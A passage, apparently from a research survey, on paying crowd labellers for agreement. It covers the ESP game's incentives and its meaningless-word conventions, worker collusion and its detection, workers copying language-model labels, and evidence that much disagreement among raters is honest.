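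Over 205 test games, the program matched its partners on 69% of 1,335 images. It matched on 81% of the 1,105 images with at least one taboo word, which implies that it matched on only about one in ten of the 230 images without any. Nearly all its success therefore depended on the taboo list. The list gave the two players something in common besides the image, and a player could guess from it by association. Human players saw the same list, but the experiment can't show how often they relied on it instead of the image.

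The program typically matched the second or third word its partner typed, so people were entering predictable words early, not just after running out of other ideas.

Robertson and colleagues also measured how predictable each label was. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits of information on average, equivalent to a word with a probability of about 1 in 590. Later labels were more predictable, and the fifth carried only 7.5 bits, or about 1 in 180. Within a single round, however, players' guesses became less predictable, rising from 8.7 bits for the first guess to 11.7 bits, or about 1 in 3,300, for guesses from the fifth onwards. Players could think of less obvious words and typed them when the obvious ones didn't match, but the game recorded only the word on which a pair agreed.

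This recording rule would favour general words even if nobody played strategically. Suppose 60% of people who see the oak would type "tree" and 10% would type "oak" without considering their partner. Two people would then both type "tree" 36% of the time and "oak" 1% of the time. "Tree" is six times as common as "oak" among the guesses, but 36 times as common among the matches. Keeping only the majority label also creates this distortion, but a requester can avoid it by keeping every label and using matches only to calculate pay.

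Scoring probably made the problem worse. Law and von Ahn attribute the common labels directly to the scoring rule, because a player's best strategy is to enter words that anyone might enter. Jain and Parkes reach the same conclusion with a model in which each player chooses how hard to think, then in what order to type the resulting words. Low effort produces only the most common words for the image, while high effort draws on the whole range. If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to put in low effort and type the most common words first. Low effort is the better choice even against a partner who thinks hard, as long as that partner also types common words first.

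The evidence that real players did this is anecdotal, according to Jain and Parkes. Some of it appears in the comments under *Google Image Labeler Game*, a September 2006 blog post by the Google engineer Cutts. One reader explained that anyone who wanted a good score would type "green" for a lawn and "orange" for a sunset. If a photograph of a dog had the word "cat" printed underneath, and "dog" was taboo, players would type "cat".

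To separate the effect of the scoring from that of the recording rule, researchers would have needed to ask similar players to describe the same images for points that didn't depend on a partner. The order of the original players' guesses can't separate the two effects, because people also think of obvious words first when they aren't trying to match anyone.

### Attempts to reward specific labels

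Google later awarded between 50 and 150 points for a match, with more for specific words. Robertson and colleagues found that these scores were only weakly related to how rare a word was. Their program chose the same first word 95% of the time whether it was trying to maximize matches or points. A human player who cared about points would also have had almost no reason to play differently from one who cared about matches.

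They suggested basing the points on how much information a label adds to those already on the image. "Red" would earn little on an image labeled "sunset" and "sky", but more on one labeled "face" and "nose". Like the Peer Truth Serum, this would give more points for matches that are unlikely to happen by chance. They also proposed making players wait, perhaps ten seconds, before a word like "black" could count, or hiding the taboo words and giving no points for matching on one. They did not test any of these ideas on players.

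Jain and Parkes give some reason to expect that better scoring would help. They prove that typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium if players care about matching on rare words and not about speed. This works in the ESP game because a player can try "oak" first and fall back on "tree" a few seconds later. A rater choosing between "offensive" and "not offensive" gets only one guess, so picking the rarer label for its reward means risking the payment for the more common one.

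Players of other agreement games responded to difficult items by giving up or typing nonsense. In a music-labelling prototype that Law and von Ahn describe, players passed on 36% of the rounds after failing to match. In Categorilla, which asked for an answer beginning with a particular letter, players often couldn't find a real one and made something up. In subjective labelling, if raters can skip comments, an agreement bonus gives them a reason to skip the contested ones, and the requester gets the fewest labels for the comments where labels are most useful.

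### Meaningless words in Google Image Labeler

Von Ahn and Dabbish thought collusion was unlikely because the game paired strangers at random. They also set the server to start games only every 30 seconds, so that friends couldn't get paired by logging in at the same moment, and prevented it from pairing two players with the same IP address.

Within a month of Google Image Labeler's launch in August 2006, players were complaining about partners who typed "carcinoma", "accretion", "diphosphonate" or "bequeathing" for unrelated images. One commenter on Cutts's post tried several obvious words for a picture of a stamp, got no match, and then pasted in seven of the strange words, of which "bequeathing" matched. The partner had typed "bequeathing", "yellow" and "stamp". Another player saw "diphosphonate" on an image's taboo list. If Google kept the original rule for taboo words, at least one earlier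 pair had scored with that word, and the game had recorded it as a label.

Random pairing didn't stop the words from spreading, because the game let players see their partner's guesses afterwards. Anyone who noticed the same odd word several times could start using it. This took almost no effort, since a player could type "bequeathing" and then carry on with real words. If 5% of partners also typed it, a second or two of work would produce a match on 5% of images. In most labelling jobs, a rater who follows a convention can't also give the honest label.

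Taboo words may also explain why players used a whole list of words. Once a pair had matched on "bequeathing", later pairs could not use it for that image and needed another word. One commenter said they planned to add "miscellany" to the list and invited others to join in. The player with the stamp tried that word too, without success.

It is less clear who started this, or why. The commenters suggested that Google was filling empty seats with programs, that advertisers were planting expensive search keywords, that vandals wanted to spoil the game, or that Google was replacing misspelt words with random ones. One concluded that it was a "rendezvous strategy", a prearranged word that strangers could use to match. Most of the other explanations don't involve the points for agreeing. But the player who pasted the list was trying to get a match, so the scoring explains at least some of the copying,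 wherever the words came from.

A few dozen blog comments can't show how common the practice was or how many labels it spoiled. Google filtered out words such as "diphosphonate" early in 2007, which was easy because hardly anyone would use them honestly. A requester can't do the same with "not offensive", because workers also give that label honestly.

Von Ahn and Dabbish had also proposed banning a word for the rest of a session once a pair had matched on it, and accepting a label only after several pairs had agreed. A group that always typed "a" would then score only once per session. The same difficulty applies to this defence, because raters choosing between two possible labels need to use the same one repeatedly.

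Law and von Ahn describe a different kind of game, Polarity, for yes-or-no questions, where giving the same answer every time is easiest. Two players see the same set of possible descriptions of something. One selects the descriptions that fit, and the other selects those that don't. Their joint score is the number of descriptions one player selects multiplied by the number the other selects, with a penalty if both select the same description.

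In Polarity, neither player can gain by selecting everything, but the two can still collude. If seven of ten descriptions fit, honest players score 7 × 3 = 21. If both see the list in the same order, they can agree that one will select the top half and the other the bottom half, and score 5 × 5 = 25 without reading the descriptions. Showing each player the list in a different random order would prevent this.

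### How many paid workers know each other

*The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) found that crowd workers helped each other open accounts and get paid, told each other about good jobs and reliable requesters, and sometimes did tasks together. Mechanical Turk itself provides no way for workers to contact each other, and requesters often assume that they don't. The study covered four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's internal equivalent, through 1,364 completed surveys and 118 interviews in India.

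According to Microsoft's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions*, the researchers learned only through the interviews that workers shared tasks. They had not set out to measure how often this happened. A requester who looks only at submitted labels could easily miss it too.

The interviews are good evidence that workers collaborate, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Gray and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals from other workers and through discussion forums, which are more likely to reach workers who have contacts.

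Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map contacts between workers on Mechanical Turk. They paid workers $1 to choose a nickname, exchange it with any other workers they knew, and enter the nicknames they received. Workers could add a link only if they knew the other person's nickname, so invented links were unlikely. The 10,354 people who took part were probably most of the active workers at the time. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link. Half of this linked group had one or two links, but one person had 321.

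The true share may be higher than the measured one, because some workers who knew each other probably didn't exchange nicknames. The measured share could also be slightly inflated, because the task itself gave workers a reason to get in touch, and Yin and colleagues had announced two small early batches on a worker forum.

The participants reported 5,268 links among more than 53 million possible pairs, so two workers picked at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a direct link. Friends labeling the same comment are therefore a very small problem for a requester who assigns items at random from a large pool. But workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own jobs and tell their friends about good ones. Yin and colleagues found that people who preferred the same types of task were more likely to be in contact, so the risk in any particular job could be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

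Forums matter more than friendships because one post can reach thousands of people. In October 2015, the Reddit forum where workers recommended jobs had 32,297 registered users. If someone posted there that a requester paid for agreement and that "not offensive" nearly always won, raters who had never been in contact could adopt the same convention. Neither study reports a case of this. Both document contact between workers, which can also improve labels, for example when one worker explains confusing instructions to another.

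### What a bonus adds to the temptation

*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) lists three forms of collusion among labellers. Workers may do a task together and submit the same answer, they may copy from others, or one person may open several accounts and answer several times. Song and colleagues cite the two network studies as showing that a large proportion of workers communicate and collaborate to earn more. This overstates the evidence, because 13.4% of the workers in Yin and colleagues' study had a link and nobody measured whether they shared labels.

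All three forms of collusion can pay under a flat fee, because the worker gets paid for someone else's work or paid twice for the same work. Duplicate labels on a platform are therefore not evidence that an agreement bonus caused them. The bonus adds a reward for the match itself.

This extra reward is largest when the requester collects few labels per item. Suppose one person controls two of the three accounts that label each comment in the batch where half the comments are offensive. The requester pays each account 10 cents for matching one of the other two, chosen at random. If that person's accounts both write "not offensive" every time, without reading anything, each earns 7.75 cents per comment, and the third rater, who is honest, earns 5.5. Three honest raters would each earn 7.5 cents. If each account had ten possible peers instead of two, the person's accounts would each earn just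 under 6 cents per comment, less than the 7.5 cents an honest rater earns among honest peers.

The two accounts also control the result. Song and colleagues point out that when two of three workers collude, a majority vote always adopts their label, even if they chose it at random.

### Rejecting work that differs from the majority

A requester can give workers a strong incentive to agree without offering a bonus. Sun, Dance and colleagues write in *How to Assure the Quality of Human Computation Tasks* that most requesters on Mechanical Turk rely on collecting several answers and taking a majority vote. The vote gives workers a reason to agree with each other only if the requester also rejects the losing answers, because workers aren't paid for rejected answers.

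A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, and Yin and colleagues explain that requesters often restrict jobs to people with a high rate. Law and von Ahn list requesters' ability to reject work without giving a reason among the ethical problems of crowdsourcing.

Suppose a requester rejects every label that differs from the majority of three honest raters. In the batch where 10% of comments are offensive, an honest rater would have 13.6% of their labels rejected, including more than half of their "offensive" labels. A rater who marked everything "not offensive" without reading would have only 11.5% rejected. Other requesters who chose workers by approval rate would therefore favour the rater who didn't read.

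The majority can also be wrong when most workers lack the skill to find the right answer. Sun and colleagues asked 30 people to translate a Chinese idiom about trying to draw a tiger and ending up with something like a dog. The correct translation was "attempting something beyond one's ability and fail", but only a minority gave it. Others translated the words literally or wrote something unrelated. The participants were not paid for agreeing, but such a payment would have rewarded the more common mistakes.

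People were better at recognising the correct translation than at producing it. When workers saw it next to the most accurate literal version, they chose it 69% of the time. Sun and colleagues used such comparisons to run a tournament in which winning answers advanced, and the correct translation was ahead after three rounds. Comparisons can make the correct answer the most common one, so a requester who wants to pay for agreement could use them for difficult hidden-answer tasks, but they would not help with own-opinion tasks.

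Requesters have gentler ways to discourage careless work. Law and von Ahn describe an experiment in which workers answered questions that the requester could verify before giving their subjective judgement. The share of invalid comments fell by 43%, and workers put in about twice the effort. With verifiable questions, workers know that someone is checking but aren't pushed toward a particular opinion.

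### Telling copying from honest agreement

Two colluding workers give the same label, but so do two good workers on an easy item. Song and colleagues therefore compare how often each pair agrees with how often they would agree if they worked separately. If a pair colludes on a share *H* of their items, the chance that they give the same label to an item is

*H* + (1 − *H*) × (chance of agreeing when working separately).

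The chance that two workers agree when working separately depends on how accurate each worker is and on which labels are correct. The requester knows neither, so the method estimates both together with *H*. Since most pairs probably don't collude, the method includes a penalty that keeps *H* at zero unless the evidence against a pair is strong. Song and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method identifies the colluding pairs given enough data.

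Detecting collusion can take many shared comments. In the 10% batch, honest raters agree on 80.6% of comments. Two raters who colluded on one comment in five and rated the rest honestly would agree on 84.5%. On 50 shared comments, that is about 42 matches instead of 40, while an honest pair's count typically varies by about 3 by chance. On 1,000 shared comments, the difference is 39 matches and the typical variation is about 12, so the collusion starts to be detectable.

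Checking every pair of raters for collusion also produces false alarms, because there are so many pairs. A hundred raters form 4,950 pairs, so even a test that wrongly flagged only one honest pair in a thousand would flag about five honest pairs in every job of that size. Song and colleagues' penalty is meant to limit these false alarms, but making it stricter also lets more colluders go undetected.

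On subjective tasks, the method can mistake honest agreement for copying, and more data would make this error worse. The method assumes that honest workers' mistakes are unrelated once the correct label is known. Suppose 100 comments in a batch contain a coded insult that most raters miss. The method will probably conclude that the correct label for these comments is "not offensive", so two raters who recognise the insult will appear to have made 100 mistakes each. If about 900 comments in the batch count as "not offensive", two independent raters with that many mistakes would share only about 11 of them. These two share all 100, which looks like clear evidence of copying.

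Some statistical models account for some items being harder than others, and Song and colleagues show how to use one of them as the baseline. This helps when a comment confuses everyone, but not when one group of raters understands it and another doesn't. A requester who removed the suspicious pair would lose the only people who had noticed the insults.

Evidence that doesn't come from the labels, such as the timing von Ahn and Dabbish planned to monitor, is safer. Two accounts that submit identical labels within seconds of each other all day are more suspicious than two that merely agree. A requester can also test a suspected pair by giving them slightly different versions of a few comments, such as one with "not" and one without. A worker who copies the other's labels without reading the comments won't notice the difference.

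### Comparing the same work with and without the bonus

None of these systems had a comparison group. Everyone who played the ESP game earned points by agreeing, and the network studies looked at workers on all kinds of jobs, however they were paid. The field evidence therefore shows that people choose safe words, learn meaningless conventions and stay in touch with each other, but not how much less they would do so under a flat fee.

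If raters' cut-offs drift as Frongillo and colleagues predict, a requester looking at the records of a long labelling job would see agreement rise over the months while the rarer label became rarer still. Raters who were simply becoming more skilled might also agree more often, but they would have no reason to abandon one of the labels. The content can also change over several months, so the requester would need to compare these raters with others who labelled the same comments for a flat fee.

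A platform could run this comparison at little cost by randomly assigning raters to a flat fee or a bonus with the same average pay. It would need about 2,300 labels in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in "offensive" labels from 17% to 14% if every label came from a different person, and more if each rater labelled many comments. Large labelling jobs easily exceed that. The platform would also have to keep each rater's individual labels, because dissenting labels could disappear without changing the majority label.

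## Workers who consult the same language model

The players who typed "bequeathing" had to learn the word from other players, but two raters who paste each comment into the same chatbot and copy its answer will match without any contact.

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for giving every comment the same label, but not the reward for copying a language model, whose labels vary with the comment. Suppose a model gives everyone the same answers and is as accurate as a careful rater, flagging 80% of the offensive comments and 10% of the others in the batch where 10% of comments are offensive. Two raters who copy it always match. Chance agreement is 0.718, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 1 − 0.718 = 0.28 points per comment, compared with 0.088 for two careful raters. The batch version of the Peer Truth Serum pays them 1 point instead of 0.31.

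Copying a model can pay even when every other rater is honest, whereas labelling by a comment's length pays only if other raters do it too. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', a lone copier in this example earns the same 0.088 points as a careful reader, without the effort. With a better model, one that flags 90% of the offensive comments and 5% of the others, the copier earns 0.107 points. Each additional rater who copies the same model increases the reward for copying.

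### How many workers use language models

Early estimates of how many workers use language models come from jobs summarising abstracts of research papers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West trained a classifier to tell human summaries from a model's, and ran it on new summaries from Mechanical Turk (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), the resulting estimate was that 33–46% of workers had used a model.

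A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), gave the task to 161 workers on Prolific and estimated the share at about a third. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had pasted text and only 9% of the rest, which suggests it was detecting real use. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, asking people not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 workers with near-certain signs of use, such as leftovers from the ChatGPT page in their text, only 11 admitted it.

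Newer figures vary much more. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded the keystrokes and pasting of 250 people who answered a survey about drones and privacy. The share who appeared to have used a model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98%, so screening by approval rate wouldn't have kept these workers out. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm which answers a model had written.

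Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to a language model. This is a count of researchers, so it can't show what share of workers used one. A single suspicious answer is enough to include a researcher, while one who never checked would report nothing. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. The signs they relied on most were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. (Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

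All these figures are for written text, and most of the detection methods need text to work on. For example, *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) proposes asking a language model whether a given message is AI-generated. A label such as "offensive" has no writing style to analyze, and a quick answer isn't a sign of chatbot use because honest raters can also choose a label within seconds. A requester can still record whether workers copy the comment or switch browser tabs, but this misses workers who use a chatbot on their phone.

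Veselovsky and colleagues expected workers to start using models for multiple-choice questions too. Copying a label from a model saves less effort than copying a summary, so it may be less common, but an agreement bonus would give workers another reason to do it.

Gold questions offer little protection, because requesters tend to choose items with obvious answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested Prolific annotators' understanding with four quotations on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. In one, a speaker describes urging their sons and daughter to vaccinate their kids, and a chatbot would easily choose the correct label, "Family & Friends".

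### Scoring agreement beyond the model's label

A requester can ask a language model for labels too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use such labels to score workers only for agreement that the model doesn't explain. Their method adapts Correlated Agreement:

1. The requester has a model label the items and sorts them into piles according to its label.
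2. Within each pile, the requester applies Correlated Agreement, subtracting a worker's matches with a peer on different items from their matches on the same item.
3. The worker's score is the average for each pile, weighted by how often the model gives that label.

With more than two labels, the requester also calculates Δ separately for each pile, so two different labels may count as a match in one pile but not in another.

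Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 comments as offensive, and two workers copy its labels. They match on every comment. If they labelled at random in the same proportions, they would match on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of comments, so a rule that only subtracts chance agreement pays them 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. If the score is instead calculated separately for the 40 flagged comments and the 60 others, it is 1 − 1 = 0 for each group, because both workers gave every comment in the group the same label and so match as often on different comments as on the same one.

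Two careful readers might both write "offensive" on 24 of the 40 comments the model flags and "not offensive" on 8, and disagree on the other 8, with each reader the stricter one on 4. They match on 80% of these comments, compared with 58% expected by chance within the group, so they score 0.22. Among the other 60 comments, they might both write "offensive" on 6 and "not offensive" on 48, and disagree on 6, with each the stricter one on 3. They match on 90% of these, compared with 74.5% expected by chance, so they score 0.155. The average of the two scores, weighted by the number of comments in each group, is 0.18.

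| Payment rule | Two careful readers | Two workers copying the requester's model | Two workers copying another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtracting chance agreement | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Comparing within the model's piles | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

In the last column, the two workers use a model that differs from the requester's on only ten comments, five in each pile. They still match each other on all ten, and the requester's labels don't account for these matches. The ten matches are enough to earn them as much as the careful readers.

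### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove their strongest result for the case where the requester's labels account for almost everything the copied labels share with each other and with the right answer. In that case, a worker who reports honestly earns at least as much as with any other strategy, apart from a small error.

A weaker assumption is enough if workers use only "naive strategies", in which a worker reports honestly on some items and guesses or copies on the rest. The assumption is that, after the requester accounts for its own model's labels, two careful workers still have more in common than two copiers do, or a copier and a careful worker. Honesty then pays more than any naive strategy.

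A worker can also read the comment and combine the model's answer with their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two workers earn more than honest ones by giving one label only when their own judgement and the model's answer both support it, and the other label otherwise. They consider such strategies complex and impractical, but a worker who reads a comment, asks a chatbot for a second opinion and defers to it when unsure does something similar, and may think this is conscientious.

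The theory also assumes that people's judgements and the model's labels are related only through the right answer. This is only an approximation on subjective tasks, where people and the model may misread the same sarcastic comment in the same way.

### Tests with simulated copying

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of human labels. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 comments on political news was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, Prolific workers compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, with two ordinary labellers and two experts per pair. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models label the same items several times. All five models are far weaker than those available in late 2026.

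The stronger assumption failed, because separate answers from one model were still correlated after the requester had accounted for another answer from that model. The weaker assumption usually held when the requester and the copiers used the same model. For hatefulness, for example, the remaining correlation was 0.165 between two people and 0.029 between two sets of GPT-4 labels. The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where two sets of its labels were more correlated (0.256) than two people's labels (0.225).

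To test whether the score could identify copiers, the researchers replaced some real workers with simulated ones. Up to a fifth copied a model, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a real worker scored higher than a simulated cheat when the copiers used GPT-4. Random scores would give 0.50.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated Agreement | Estimated error rates | Conditioned on the model |
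|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The fourth column shows results for a standard statistical method that estimates each worker's error rates and the correct labels together. Conditioning on the model's labels made a large difference only for the chatbot comparisons. On the other three tasks, ordinary Correlated Agreement was nearly as good.

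The new score's main advantage was avoiding poor results. Its average never fell below 0.78 in any of the 20 combinations of task and model. Every other method fell below 0.70 at least once, including one that counted only matches that differed from the model's label. Some of these methods beat the new score in particular cases. When copiers used GPT-3.5 on the chatbot comparisons, the method that estimates error rates scored 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the new score.

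Surprisingly, the method worked for GPT-4 on those comparisons, even though its weaker assumption had failed there. This is probably because copiers never made up more than about a fifth of the crowd, so the method mostly compared them with workers who answered for themselves. If most workers copied GPT-4, the method would mostly compare copiers with each other, and they could outscore the careful workers.

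Because a requester may not know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several models and keeping each worker's lowest score. This worked when the copiers chose between two models and the requester had labels from both. If every copier used a different model, their labels would have less in common and older methods could detect the copying, but many workers probably use one of a few popular chatbots.

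These tests show how well the rule can rank workers, but not whether it would make anyone read more carefully, because no worker earned money under it. The ranking is also too unreliable to justify rejecting anyone's work, since a figure of 0.85 means that a real worker scores below a simulated cheat about one time in seven. Some of the real workers may have been careless, which would make the method look worse than it is.

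### The careful worker who agrees with the model

A worker who reads all 100 comments and honestly reaches the same verdicts as the model submits the same labels as someone who copied the model's verdicts. Any rule based only on labels must therefore pay the two equally. Under the conditioned score, both earn nothing, apart from chance variation.

The few raters who recognise a coded insult can look like copiers, as they can in Song and colleagues' test for collusion. Here this happens when the model also recognises the insult, and these raters then earn no credit for it when the method compares them with peers who miss it. If the model misses the insult, they earn credit whenever the method compares them with each other.

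As models improve, this affects more and more of the honest work. The next table applies the conditioned score to two careful raters in the 10% batch. The last column shows the smallest bonus scale that covers 1 cent of reading effort.

| Model flags offensive comments | Model flags other comments | Careful readers' score | Bonus scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.061 | 17 cents |
| 90% | 5% | 0.039 | 26 cents |
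| 99% | 1% | 0.009 | $1.10 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | No amount is enough |

If the model is perfect, careful raters' labels differ from the model's only where the raters make mistakes, and in this example those mistakes are unrelated to one another. If raters tended to make the same mistakes, the rule would reward them for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and intend their method for tasks on which human judgement is still the standard.

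That standard is already doubtful on some labelling tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Language models agreed with the human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other. Another 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts, agreed with those annotators less. On tasks like these, a crowd worker who copied a model might submit better labels than one who read the texts. But similar rates of agreement don't show that models and people disagree about the same texts, so human labels may still add information.

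Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study the cost of keeping workers attentive when the requester gives them an AI assistant. If the assistant is wrong on 1% of items, even a perfect checker improves only one label in a hundred. If checking an item takes effort worth 1 cent, the requester would have to pay $1 per correct label to make checking worthwhile for the worker. Yin, Su and Li prove that, to keep workers checking, any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as the assistant's error rate approaches zero. Their proof also covers agreement checks, assuming that a match depends on whether the worker's label is correct.

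The proposed solution is for the requester to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on a random share of items and pay a bonus for each correction. With planted errors on 5% of items, a 20-cent bonus costs the requester only about 1 cent per item, and it covers the worker's 1 cent of effort in checking each item, however accurate the assistant normally is.

Planting errors in the assistant's suggestions also distinguishes an honest worker who usually agrees with the assistant from one who always accepts its answer. But a requester can't plant errors in a worker's own chatbot. The requester can instead include items that models are known to get wrong, though these make the batch less typical and become harder to find as models improve. Both approaches require a known correct answer, so they suit hidden-answer tasks. On own-opinion tasks, a rater who accepts the planted suggestion may actually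 agree with it.

Whether it matters that honest agreement with the model earns nothing also depends on the task. If the goal is correct labels, the requester already has the model's labels, and human labels are useful mainly where they improve on those. A worker who agrees with the model has still done the reading, which is a reason to pay a flat fee as well as any bonus. In an opinion survey, people who agree with the model are part of the result. A researcher who removed everyone with a low score would lose many of them and overstate how much the public disagrees with the model.

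Velutharambath and colleagues suggest considering laboratory or supervised online sessions when a study depends on authentic human answers. Researchers could also use a small supervised group to estimate how much copying takes place in a large remote job, even though nobody can tell which individual labels are copies. If supervised raters agree with the model on 80% of comments and similar remote raters agree on 95%, about three quarters of the remote labels would have to be copies to explain the difference.

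## What existing label sets show about honest disagreement

A requester who pays for agreement, or removes workers who seldom agree, needs to know how much of the disagreement is honest. In one example, four annotators scored how close in meaning the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were, on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. None of them would have earned a bonus that required an exact match, even though each also wrote a short explanation and so was probably not clicking at random.

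The example comes from the Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in which research teams try to predict how people's labels vary. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) places the task in a line of research going back more than twenty years. Many of the researchers it cites, including Aroyo and Welty in their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that datasets should preserve disagreement instead of resolving it.

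Disagreement is just as common in labels for offensive language. Three crowd workers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in the HateXplain dataset as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Each of those posts has at least one label that matches neither of the others, so a plain agreement payment would have paid nothing for at least 16% of the training labels.

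Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether carelessness caused the disagreement by comparing the words that workers had highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of workers on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. This overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels. Their average overlap was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

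This suggests that many workers noticed the same things but disagreed about which label they warranted. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who only scans for slurs would highlight many of the same words as a careful reader. The test also leaves out most of the disagreement, because at least one worker had chosen "normal" on 57% of the contested test posts. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three workers per post, the one who disagreed with the other two may have misread the post.

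Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Organisciak (2015), in *Design Problems in Crowdsourcing*, found that even attentive, trustworthy workers interpreted instructions differently. An agreement bonus might push them towards the most common interpretation, which may not be the one the requester meant. Clearer instructions are a more direct solution. In Organisciak's experiments, putting the instructions in a window that workers had to close before starting greatly improved the work.

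### How much beliefs and backgrounds matter

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about themselves. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but did not insult anyone.

Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (r = −0.51), as did more conservative workers (r = −0.37). If ratings and beliefs both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.51 means about two thirds of the people with above-average scores on that scale would rate the posts as less offensive than average. Random clicking would not explain a pattern like this, because it would weaken the correlation.

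The difference between racial groups was smaller. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white workers rated them 3.59. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen Black worker would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white worker only about 58% of the time.

Conservatives were stricter than liberals about swearing (r = 0.17) but more lenient about anti-Black posts. A rater can therefore be in the minority on one kind of post and in the majority on another, and an average over all posts can hide both differences. Black and white workers didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, which surprised Sap and colleagues.

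This may be one reason why Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found few general differences between groups in four datasets of harmful language. Their model allows for some raters being stricter overall and some posts being worse overall. In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the raters predicted their ratings by itself, but combinations did matter. For example, older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones. When they divided the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

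Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed some real differences. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed, and both questions are close to asking for the label again.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein had more success with the fourth dataset in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023). They trained a model to predict individual ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error fell from 0.88 with only the text to 0.69 when it also had the raters' backgrounds and their answers to a survey about online content. But adding only race, or only the rater's view on whether toxic comments are a problem, barely changed the error. Most raters had a unique combination of answers, so the model may have learned the habits of individuals as well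 as differences between groups.

The 2025 shared task produced similar evidence. The winning system predicted raters' labels much better when it was given examples of their earlier labels, while demographic information made a negligible difference. However, another team's system did benefit from information about raters' nationality and ethnicity.

Predictable disagreement isn't necessarily honest, though. A worker who always writes "not ironic" without reading is easy to predict. The winning system had raters' earlier labels but still got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Much of the disagreement about irony therefore remains unexplained, and some of it could be carelessness.

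### When one rater in five is offended

Suppose 20% of raters find a comment offensive and 80% don't, and an offended rater knows roughly what the split is. The table shows what that rater can expect to earn if the other raters are honest. The base-rate rule is the Peer Truth Serum with fixed base rates.

| Payment rule | Writes "offensive" | Writes "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.20 | 0.80 |
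| Base-rate rule, 10% of all labels are "offensive" | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| Base-rate rule, 30% of all labels are "offensive" | 0.67 | 1.14 |

If the bonus rewards only agreement, the offended rater earns four times as much by hiding the reaction. If the bonus is divided by each label's base rate, the rater earns more by answering honestly in the batch where 10% of labels are "offensive", but not in the 30% batch, where this comment draws fewer "offensive" labels than average. A requester could therefore give the same rater a financial reason to hide the reaction by adding more offensive comments to the batch.

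In the 10% batch, the other 80% of raters also earn more by writing "offensive" if they know the split. They will answer honestly only if they think fewer than 10% of their peers are offended. The rule relies on people taking their own reaction as a sign of how others react, and raters who already know whether they are in the minority or the majority have less reason to do that.

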